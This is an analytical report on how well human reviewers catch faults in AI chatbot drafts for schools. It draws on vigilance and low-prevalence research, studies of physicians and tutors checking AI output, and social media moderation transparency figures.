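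People whose minds had wandered were less accurate in both groups. On displays that contained a target, participants reported mind wandering more often when targets were rare. Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of the results from those displays, and the best one included mind wandering but not prevalence. They still concluded that mind wandering explains much of the low-prevalence effect but not all of it.

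That caution is right, and the paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. The study did not assign participants to let their minds wander, so a person losing interest for other reasons may both miss targets and report stray thoughts. The winning model beat several rivals only narrowly, and the fullest model still showed a direct effect of prevalence. The models also gave each participant a personal baseline, which may have absorbed some of the difference between the two groups. However, the constant questions probably pulled people's attention back to the task, so the study may understate how often minds wander in ordinary work.

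If Dewis and colleagues are largely right, telling reviewers to be less strict won't be enough. A reviewer who isn't taking in the words can't apply any criterion to them and needs a break or a change of task.

### Planted targets and second readers

Many countries require airports to use software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. One block had 250 displays, 10% of them with a target. Another had 250 similar displays plus 50 extra trials with feedback. For about half of the students, the extra trials all contained a target and were scattered through the block. For the rest, the extra trials came together in the middle, and half of these trials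 contained a target. Both versions raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

In the next experiments, the benefit was largely limited to the kind of target planted most often. Students now looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared among the planted targets. When every planted target was of one kind, detection of the other kind did not improve. In the fourth experiment, with 81 students, the more common letter made up 80% of the planted targets, and its hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other letter's hit rate rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Eye tracking showed that people tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the uneven gains. For a school, this suggests that planted arithmetic errors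 might make reviewers better at catching arithmetic errors without helping them catch cases where the chatbot missed signs of distress.

An older study, Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), was less encouraging. It simulated the Australian practice in which two people read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative it tested, only one person read each image at first and used the time saved to read images with planted targets and get feedback on them. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Only 14 people, mostly students, acted as first readers in each of the two experiments.

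In both experiments, people probably found more of the real targets when others were planted, but they also raised more false alarms. When the targets were blurred discs resembling tumours, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and there was no sign of better sensitivity than with double reading. At that rate, a school with 9,900 fault-free conversations would have 1,980 false alarms. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

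The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Becker and colleagues compared planted targets with no remedy, while Chen and Howe compared them with a second reader. The targets also differed in how easy they were to recognize. A T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks straight at it, so encouraging people to look harder causes few false alarms, but a blurred disc on a noisy background remains doubtful however long they look. Wrong arithmetic is similarly easy to recognize on a direct look, while poor teaching remains as hard to judge as the disc.

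How much a second reader adds depends on whether the two people miss the same faults. If each misses 30% of faults independently, both will miss only 9%, but if they both miss the same faults, the second reader adds nothing. Evidence on double reading is mixed. Kunar and colleagues cite work by Wolfe's group as showing that it reduces the low-prevalence effect, while Becker and colleagues and Chen and Howe cite that group's work for the opposite conclusion. Double reading would also increase the district's reviewers from 202 to 404, not counting the work of settling disagreements.

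### From images to conversations

The signals in vigilance experiments are often very brief. In two of the tasks that Kamrud and colleagues used, a new image appeared every two seconds and stayed for between 75 and 300 milliseconds, so a person who blinked could miss it. A chatbot's reply stays on the screen, so a reviewer can reread it.

Klein and Feltmate report that in 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the research of his time that the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection over time, does not occur when signals stay in view. Hemmerich and colleagues add that people do better when they control the pace. So someone who reads finished transcripts at her own speed may not show the steep fall in detection that Mackworth found in the first half hour.

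It offers much less protection against the low-prevalence effect. In Becker's, Dewis's, and Chen and Howe's experiments, participants could look at each image for as long as they liked before answering. Under double reading, Chen and Howe's first readers spent about 14 or 15 seconds on an image before declaring it clear, which is close to the 15 seconds per draft assumed in the queueing example above. People still miss rare targets in these conditions because they choose to stop looking, and a reviewer can just as easily choose to skim.

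Mammography is probably the best guide, because the image is static, the reader is a trained professional and the stakes are high. Kunar and colleagues cite a clinical study that found no decline in detection over time, and another that found the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, in working breast screeners. If the same holds for chat review, the rarity of faults will be a bigger problem than long hours.

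Conditions vary between the four forms of review. Someone auditing past conversations has the most control over her pace. In pre-send approval, a queue sets the pace, and at one draft every 11 seconds, as in the Eedi simulation, being able to reread a message helps little. Live monitoring is most like Mackworth's clock because messages keep arriving in several windows whether or not anyone is looking. In flagged review, the screener raises the prevalence of faults in what people read, from 1% to about 14% in the table of assumed figures for 10,000 conversations, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect considerably.

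Prevalence also has to be measured separately for each kind of fault. Eedi's tutors often found something to change in a draft, but hardly ever a factual error. Becker and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's success at finding a target depended on how common that particular target was. If this holds for text, tutors who often shorten wordy questions may be no better at catching a rare wrong number.

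Reading could also be harder than searching because reviewers have to understand the text to spot a fault. Anyone who looks at the T will recognise it, but a reviewer has to work out the highest common factor to see that the one given is wrong. The letter experiments therefore leave out most of this difficulty.

None of these experiments involved reading whole passages. The task with four-legged creatures used single words. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* suggests that people may become more likely to download malware as they work through an email inbox, which would be a decline in attention during reading. It offers this as a possibility to explore. It also questions how far laboratory findings apply to offices, because laboratory tasks are often duller and less demanding than real work.

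### An experiment on chat transcripts

In a direct test, researchers would give teachers real student conversations in which experts had already identified every fault. They would randomly vary the share of conversations with a fault, say 1%, 5% or 25%, and whether teachers read at their own pace or from a queue. Each session would last as long as a real shift, and the study would run for several weeks. The researchers would record faults caught and false alarms for each half hour and each kind of fault, and occasionally ask teachers what they were thinking about.

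The 1% condition would cost the most. To measure a hit rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points, the teachers would have to encounter roughly 80 faults, which means reading 8,000 conversations. At the pace and pay used in the staffing estimates, this would take 194 hours and cost about £6,900. Comparing the early and late parts of a shift, or measuring the hit rate separately for each kind of fault, would take several times as much reading and money. Even so, the cost is small compared with the £8.2 million a year that the example district would spend on reviewers.

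The district could also use the results to decide what to fix. If hits and false alarms fell together, reviewers would probably be getting stricter about what they flag or paying less attention, and clearer instructions or more breaks might be enough. If hits fell while false alarms rose, reviewers would be getting worse at telling good replies from bad, and the district would have to shorten shifts or give each person fewer subjects to review.

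## Whether reviewers notice mistakes in well-written drafts

Reviewers may also miss faults in a chatbot's drafts because most of the drafts are fine. Checking a machine's output less because it is usually right is called automation complacency. It differs from tiredness, which builds up over a shift and eases after a break. A complacent reviewer may approve even the first draft of the morning without really checking it.

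Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, distinguish overreliance, where a reviewer believes that the AI knows more than she does, from complacency, where she could judge the draft herself but assumes that she needn't. In five of their six experiments, participants checked a single piece of AI output, such as a marketing email, so they had little time to tire. In two of these five, Le and Kunz analysed whether participants accepted a text that contained an error, and those who reported more complacency were more likely to accept it.

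Many researchers use a broader term, automation bias, for relying too much on automated output and discounting evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Schools at least partly control the interface and accountability.

### Physicians approving replies to patients

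The closest experiment to pre-send approval comes from medicine. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the four drafts that contained them. One had a typo in a medication's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

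PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four errors in AI-drafted replies. At least 13 of them (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits, so at least 20% must have edited a draft and still left the error in it. An edit therefore doesn't show that a reviewer has checked the whole message, even if a vendor offers its edit rate as evidence of careful oversight.

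Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, so the low-prevalence effect can't explain much of the physicians' failure to notice errors, and reviewing 18 messages is less tiring than working a full shift. Complacency is a more plausible explanation, since 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. But all of them worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the sick child when writing their own reply.

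### Tutors checking an AI's judgement

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared the judgments of 47 trained tutors with and without an AI's help. The tutors read short messages praising a student and decided whether the praise was effective, which meant praising a specific effort rather than just saying "good job". They judged 20 messages without help and 20 on each of several screens that showed the AI's verdict, which was right 80% of the time.

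| What the tutors saw | Tutors' errors where the AI was wrong | Tutors' errors where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 52% | 25% |
| AI verdict | 66% | 21% |
| AI verdict with written reasons | 75% | 16% |

The first row shows how tutors judged the same kinds of message when they couldn't see the AI's verdict. They misjudged about half of the messages that the AI got wrong, probably because these were hard for anyone. Seeing the wrong verdict raised that share by 14 percentage points. Most of the missed errors in this study therefore came from the difficulty of the judgement rather than the AI's influence. If the same is true of the physicians, better attention alone would recover only some of the errors they missed.

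Written reasons made tutors more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 70% without AI to 73% with verdicts and reasons, and they took longer. These results suggest that if a vendor added an explanation to each draft to help reviewers, they would also approve more bad drafts.

### Doubting a rating without changing one's own

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience checked an AI's ratings of 12 teaching videos. They first scored each video themselves, from 1 to 5, on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. Dong and colleagues had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were clear enough to count. The instructions warned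 that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the sound ratings. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. By the signal detection formulas in the previous section, the overall rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of 0.7. The experts had trouble telling wrong ratings from right ones and were also reluctant to object. With a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but objected to 29% of the sound ratings.

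Experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them after a planted error in the AI's rating and 17% after a sound rating. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad rating without acting on it, but the study's design suggests a simpler explanation. Revision was optional, and an expert who has already given a video 4 and then sees the AI give it 1 can correctly record her disagreement and keep her 4. Of the revisions made after a planted error, only 17% moved towards the false score.

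Failing to act on a doubt does more damage when reviewers approve messages before they are sent. A tutor who vaguely doubts a faulty hint but approves it anyway has let the fault through. The 44% therefore probably overestimates how many faults such reviewers would stop, even if their judgement were just as good.

### What teachers do in ordinary use

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 feedback drafts that 117 teachers handled on Tutoria, a platform for marking short written answers. The teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, close to the rate in the Eedi trial. About half the teachers never edited a draft, while the most active tenth edited roughly two-thirds or more of theirs. When teachers did edit, they often shortened the feedback and removed explanation.

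These records don't show how many faults the teachers missed. A teacher who never edits isn't necessarily careless, because the average teacher saw only 11.5 drafts and some saw far fewer. But draft quality alone is unlikely to explain such large differences between teachers. A school could test this by giving the same 50 drafts to several teachers and comparing what they change.

### Surface errors, deep errors and omissions

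How often people catch an error depends heavily on what they need to know to notice it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of simple errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors they could notice only by understanding the rules for what counts, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

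In EduPanel, a biology video placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI noticed the mistake. A reviewer who didn't know the biology could not have caught it by being more careful.

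*For the Record*, a review of AI-drafted notes in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to notice because there is no wrong word to catch the reader's eye. The direct evidence on people is less clear. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. In the patient-message experiment, 5 of the 20 physicians flagged the missed ketoacidosis, and no more than 7 caught any of the other errors. With so few physicians, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

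Physicians notice some omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who used AI summaries of patients' records reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. We can't tell from their reports how many omissions they overlooked.

AI reviewers have a much clearer weakness in noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues showed several AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one faulty, along with the transcript of the consultation. The judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it had an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. A school that uses a second AI model to back up its human reviewers shouldn't expect it to catch what the first model left out, such as a response to a sign of distress.

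### How well these results apply to tutoring

The studies that most resemble approving a draft before it is sent have small samples. If 5 of 20 physicians caught an error, the rate among physicians generally could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. The larger studies recruited mainly online workers for short tasks, where a mistake harmed nobody. The low detection rates still don't look like a fluke, since several research groups found them with different people and materials, but a school shouldn't plan as if 33% or 44% were a rate measured in teachers.

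Some human review also works well. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. A checker can compare such a note with what someone said. An Eedi tutor also had something to check against, because she knew the question and the right answer, whereas a physician replying to a parent had to make a diagnosis. Short mathematics hints may therefore be easier to check than the patient messages were.

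People don't always defer to AI. Interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring describes fact-checkers who sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. In a separate experiment with more than 225 radiologists, AI assistance didn't raise average accuracy, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. These systems gave probabilities, which people may find easier to dismiss than a polished paragraph.

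A more serious objection is that the experiments contain far more errors than current tutoring products. About a fifth of the items were faulty in the studies of physicians, tutors and video experts, but natural error rates are lower. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports errors in 7% of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a statistics mock exam, even though the instructors had supplied the correct answers. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an oncology study in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. In the Eedi trial, the known rate of factual errors was 5 in 3,617, or 0.14%.

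Lower error rates probably make reviewers less reliable, for the reasons given in the previous section, but they also give them fewer mistakes to miss. Suppose reviewers miss two-thirds of faulty drafts, as the physicians did. Out of 10,000 drafts, about 1,480 faulty ones would reach students at the experiment's error rate of 22%, about 470 at 7%, and 9 at 0.14%. Students gain more from a chatbot that makes fewer errors than from any plausible improvement in reviewing.

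At the lowest rate, reviewers would catch about five factual errors in 10,000 drafts. Reading those drafts at 11 seconds each, the pace implied by the Eedi simulation, would take 31 hours and cost about £1,080 in tutor pay, or more than £200 per error caught. The pay rate is an actual average, but the pace is an estimate, the share of errors caught comes from physicians, and the true error rate could be higher. Even so, approving every message looks like an expensive way to correct facts. It would be easier to justify if it also improved the teaching or caught the rare message that could do serious harm.

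### Holding reviewers accountable

Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 retail workers, to test whether accountability for checking reduces complacency. Some participants read that they had to verify the AI's output thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the work to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review it. In the first experiment, the AI had written four social media posts for a clothing shop. One falsely said that the shop was open around the clock, and another promised free shipping on every order.

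Each one-point drop in how accountable people felt was associated with a rise of 0.14 to 0.32 points in the complacency they reported. Each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting a faulty text by about 1.4 to 1.75. Combined, these figures mean that a one-point drop in felt accountability raised those odds by roughly 10% to 17% through complacency. This effect is modest, and smaller than the paper's emphasis on accountability as the main cause might suggest.

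The causal evidence is also weaker than six experiments would normally provide. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but their main analyses used people's own reports of how accountable and complacent they were. Feeling accountable had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted a faulty text, and for the false shipping offer the estimate was in the opposite direction. Accountability probably helps, but a school can't use these results to predict how many more faults its reviewers would catch.

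In the later experiments, low accountability was most strongly linked to complacency when participants imagined having a complex task and several other urgent jobs. That is fairly close to the situation of a teacher approving drafts between lessons, so accountability might help most there. Complacent people were also less willing to check when their work was part of a team's. A school that adds a second reader should therefore keep the two from seeing each other's decisions, or each may leave the checking to the other.

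More complacent participants were more inclined to trust a faulty warranty letter when they expected to be evaluated on whether they had followed procedure, but not when they expected to be evaluated on the result. Logging whether a teacher clicked "approve" on every draft makes her accountable only for procedure. To hold her accountable for results, someone has to reread some of the drafts she approved, or plant errors and count how many she catches.

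Bonuses may do little to make reviewers more accurate. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, and the offer made no meaningful difference. But the prize was small and most people couldn't win it, so the scheme of Yin and colleagues, which pays for each planted error caught, might still work.

### Changing the screen

Approval screens usually make it easier to accept a draft than to fix it. Beck and colleagues tested a similar imbalance by requiring half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. In signal detection terms, the extra work made people stricter about reporting errors but no better at telling right figures from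 wrong ones.

A school could reverse that pressure by letting reviewers reject a draft with one click and leave the rewriting to the chatbot or a colleague. They would probably reject more good drafts too, so the option is better suited to serious faults than to clumsy hints.

Asking reviewers for reasons could help or backfire, depending on which decisions require them. If only rejections need a reason, reviewers have even more incentive to approve. It would be better to ask for a short note on a few randomly chosen approvals, such as which step of the working the reviewer checked. Participants in Le and Kunz's high-accountability groups had to justify their decisions, but they also expected a manager to review them, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

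Having reviewers answer before they see the draft is promising for mathematics. A tutor who has typed 3 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9 will find it harder to overlook a 2 in the chatbot's message, and the software can compare the two answers for her. In EduPanel, experts first scored alone, and their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's genuine ratings. But no group saw the AI's ratings first, and no group scored twice without AI, so answering first may not have caused the improvement.

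Entering an answer also takes time. In the earlier example of a class of 30, reviewing drafts kept 7.5 people busy at 15 seconds each. If entering an answer took another ten seconds (an assumed figure), the class would need 12.5 people. Asking for an answer on a random tenth of drafts would raise the load only to 8, but would protect fewer messages. Tutoria uses a quicker version, in which teachers mark a student's answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI writes its feedback. The teacher makes the central judgement herself, although Borchers and colleagues didn't test whether this helps her catch errors.

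To notice omissions, a reviewer may need a specific question to answer. Fox and colleagues improved their AI judges by having them list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but even the more sensitive version flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission. A human reviewer could similarly answer "Has the student said anything about being unsafe or alone?" before she sees the chatbot's reply. The question would direct her to the student's own words, which she might otherwise skim.

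## What social media moderation shows about review at volume

Social media companies have moderated text and images by the million for years, but people review very little of that material. TikTok reported 189 million monthly users in the European Union and 3,738 moderators in its August 2026 figures, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. That is one moderator for about 50,600 users. At the same ratio, the 50,000-student district in the staffing example would employ one reviewer, not the 202 it would need to approve every draft.

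Many of these figures exist because of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the largest platforms must publish reports every six months on their moderation teams and the error rates of their moderation software. The first reports in a common format came out in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025.

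### How a post reaches a moderator

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how content usually moves through moderation. Limits on how fast an account can post stop some automated abuse. Matching software then looks for copies of text, images and videos that Meta has already judged to break its rules, and typically removes them. For new material, an AI model can remove a post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a moderator. Moderators receive these referrals along with users' reports. Software ranks the queue by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Moderators often specialise in one policy area or region.

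The software decides more cases on its own for some types of violation than for others. These figures are for Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Type of violation | Removals | Share removed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 0.15 million | 68% |
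| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All types | 23.8 million | 81% |

Without spam, the overall figure falls to 66%. Of the 4.5 million removals that software did not make, half were for bullying, hateful conduct, or violence and incitement. Whether a remark is bullying depends on context, as does whether teaching is bad. It matters who wrote the remark and to whom, and a moderator may have to read a whole exchange to decide.

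TikTok automates even more. It removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and software handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, Social Media Today reported. In the first half of 2026, the share was 94.1% of about 104 million. TikTok (2025) counted only 27.8 million in the first half of 2025, but the later total included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Comments are short and numerous, so adding them could raise the automated share even if TikTok handled videos the same way as before.

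### Workload and speed

TikTok has cut its number of EU moderators by 41% since October 2024, when it had 6,354. If people made the other 5.9% of removals in the first half of 2026, each moderator removed about 1,640 items, or 13 per working day (assuming 125 working days). Moderators also read many items that they leave up. Assuming they removed one in ten of the items they read, each judged about 130 a day. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators whose work isn't tied to a particular language (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). YouTube gave no context for that category, so the figure can't be compared with TikTok's total.

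The time a platform takes to act on a report mostly reflects how long the report waits in a queue. Meta's staff manually review all notices of allegedly illegal content on Facebook, and the median time from notice to first action was 9.2 hours. TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today's account of TikTok's first filing under the EU's hate speech code. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a median of about one minute for acting on users' reports on Snapchat in the second half of 2025. That median covers only reports that led to action, and Snap credits better prioritisation and automation for the speed, so it is a poor guide to how fast a person can read. A school could tolerate a nine-hour delay in correcting a wrong sum, but not in responding to a student who has written that no one will help.

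The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their moderation software, but not the accuracy of their human moderators. Platforms also don't have to report how many items a moderator judges in a shift, how long each one takes, or how often two moderators agree. The industry therefore offers little public evidence on whether reviewers become less accurate as the day goes on, and laboratory studies of vigilance remain the better guide.

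Platforms must describe the training and assistance they give moderators, but they don't have to measure the moderators' health. The risk to their health is serious enough that Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Automation may make each remaining hour of review harder, because when software removes nearly all the spam and sorts the queue by severity, moderators see fewer dull items and more threats and abuse. Seeing violations more often should help them stay alert, for the reasons given in the section on attention, but it also exposes them to more disturbing material.

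### What the stated accuracy means

The new reports include three measures of automated moderation. Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules. Recall is another name for the hit rate. Accuracy is normally the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave an item up. Trujillo and colleagues collected the platforms' own figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
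|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's figures show that accuracy means little when violations are rare. If all three figures describe the same set of items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules. In every million items, the software would have caught 16 of about 10,800 violations and wrongly removed two or three other items. Software that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. A school told that a screener is 99% accurate should therefore ask what share of violations it catches and how many acceptable items it flags.

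TikTok's recall figure is identical to the share of violating content that it says its software handled without human review. If TikTok used that share as its recall, the figure leaves out every violation that neither software nor people found, so the true recall must be lower.

Comparing platforms is also risky because the law doesn't define accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by researchers at Meta, observes that a platform could calculate accuracy by having people re-review a random sample of decisions, or by counting the decisions that were not overturned on appeal. With the second method, a platform could raise its measured accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

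The choice of denominator can make errors look small too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If the total was 200 billion, that could still mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals. The percentage also doesn't show what share of Meta's removals were wrong. Using the earlier table of 10,000 school conversations, a vendor could honestly report false alarms as about 5% of all conversations or as 86% of those that the software flags.

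### What appeals reveal about mistakes

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the Act's first two years. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong.

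Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. Users appeal 60 of the wrongful removals and 140 of the correct ones, and the platform decides every appeal correctly. It reverses 30% of the appealed decisions, although only 2% of its removals were wrong. The 60 reversals are 0.6% of all removals, which understates the error rate because nobody appealed the other 140 wrongful removals. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, compares these unseen errors to unreported crimes. Some groups of users are also more likely to appeal than others, so no standard correction can turn appeals into an error rate.

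Agarwal and colleagues show that reversals can still set a minimum for the number of errors. A platform that reverses a decision on the original evidence and under the same rules concedes an error, so there must be at least as many errors as such reversals, whoever chooses to appeal. In their example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves unjustified. Reversing only 10,000 would not have shown that it met the target.

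Snap's figures for child abuse imagery nearly allow this calculation. *Avrupa Birliği* (2026), Snap's EU transparency page, reports that in 2025 the company's scanning software flagged 189,057 items as possible abuse imagery, and Snap took 61,774 enforcement actions under that policy. Users appealed 12,246 of these actions, and Snap overturned 1,012, which is 8.3% of the appeals but only 1.6% of the actions. Snap can also overturn a correct decision if its policy has since changed, and it doesn't report how many of the 1,012 it overturned for that reason, so 1.6% may not be a strict minimum for its error rate.

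The two numbers also have to cover the same decisions. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million. The reinstatements equal 4.8% of removals, twice the 2.4% error rate implied by TikTok's stated precision in the EU. Both rates can be right because the EU rate covers only automated decisions in the EU, over six months, and includes comments and advertisements. A school that wants to test a vendor's promised error rate would similarly need complaints about its own students' conversations, from the period the promise covers.

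Reversal rates also vary too much to describe moderation in general. Worldwide, Snap reinstated 6.8% of the locked accounts whose owners appealed in the second half of 2025. The rate was 23% for spam and under 2% for harassment. These differences could reflect how often moderators were wrong, which users appealed, or how readily Snap reversed its decisions.

### When outsiders review the decision

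When users appeal to a platform, the people who review the appeal follow the same rules as the first moderators and have similar training, so they may repeat the original mistake. Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body such as the Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. The Centre's staff judged whether platforms had followed their own policies, and they disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where they could review the content. They disagreed in 52% of cases where the platform had removed a post and 63% where it had left up a post that someone wanted removed.

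These cases were even more heavily selected than ordinary appeals. A user had to care enough to file a dispute, and the platform usually had to hand over the content. In another 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform didn't supply it and the Appeals Centre decided for the user by default. Including those would raise the share to 88% without adding evidence about the quality of moderation. The 59% is better evidence about difficult cases, in which a careful outside reader often applied a platform's rules differently from the platform itself. Decisions took 65 days on average, which is too slow to help a student with homework.

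Small changes in how people apply a rule can also alter the measured rate of violations. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025. Meta attributes this to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label its samples, not to a change in what people saw. Davy's preferred performance measures, including precision, recall and prevalence, all depend on such human judgements. A school that retrains its reviewers in January could see its fault rate jump even if the chatbot is no worse. It could check by having the retrained staff mark some of the autumn's conversations again.

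Extra checking by qualified people doesn't always improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2019 study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed benefits. The board picked 5–10% of its draft opinions at random for a quality review, which let researchers compare reviewed and unreviewed cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases came back on appeal. The board's process resembles pre-send approval more closely than most content moderation does, because reviewers saw the decision while it was still a draft. However, legal opinions are much longer than tutoring messages, and a review could improve a draft in ways that don't affect appeals.

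### What carries over to schools

Schools would gain less than platforms do from having software handle repetitive violations and people handle those that depend on context. Much of a platform's efficiency comes from matching, which can apply one person's decision about an image to thousands of copies. Chatbots rarely repeat a wrong explanation word for word, so a reviewer has to work through the mathematics each time. Matching can help with a fixed list of banned material, but it can't detect when a hint gives away too much of the answer.

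A harder problem for schools is that platforms depend heavily on user reports. On Snapchat, 73% of enforcement actions for self-harm and suicide followed a user's report, and the other 27% followed detection by software. For harassment, reports accounted for 98%. A student alone with a chatbot has no friend in the conversation who might notice that something is wrong. School monitoring companies employ reviewers who could respond, but only after software flags the student. Snapchat's software was evidently not enough, even though Snap has far more data and engineers than any school district.

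Complaints will also reveal fewer faults in a school than on social media. Someone whose post is removed usually notices and may be angry enough to appeal, while a student who believes a wrong explanation has no reason to complain. Agarwal and colleagues' reasoning still gives the school an upper limit on the screener's hit rate. In the table of 10,000 conversations, the screener catches 80 of 100 faults. If students and teachers report five of the 20 it missed, the hit rate can be at most 80 out of 85, or 94%. The true rate is 80%, and the limit moves closer to it only as people report more of the missed faults.

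Better reporters would help. Facebook users sent Meta 653,888 notices of allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025, and Meta removed or restricted content after 19% of them. "Trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities recognise for their expertise, sent 401 notices, and Meta acted on 79% of them. Another 339 trusted-flagger notices, which Meta couldn't assign to Facebook or Instagram, led to no action. Including them would lower the rate to 43%, still more than twice the rate for ordinary users. Trained teachers who report doubtful chatbot replies might give reviewers better leads than a general complaint button, though they would first have to see the replies.

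Unlike TikTok's moderators, school reviewers may know the student. A moderator who reads "I won't be here next week" has to judge it from the text and perhaps some account history. A form tutor may know that the student's family is moving, or that the student has stopped eating lunch with her friends, and can ask her about the message in the morning. Outsourcing review to a distant team would lose much of this advantage, as pooling does.

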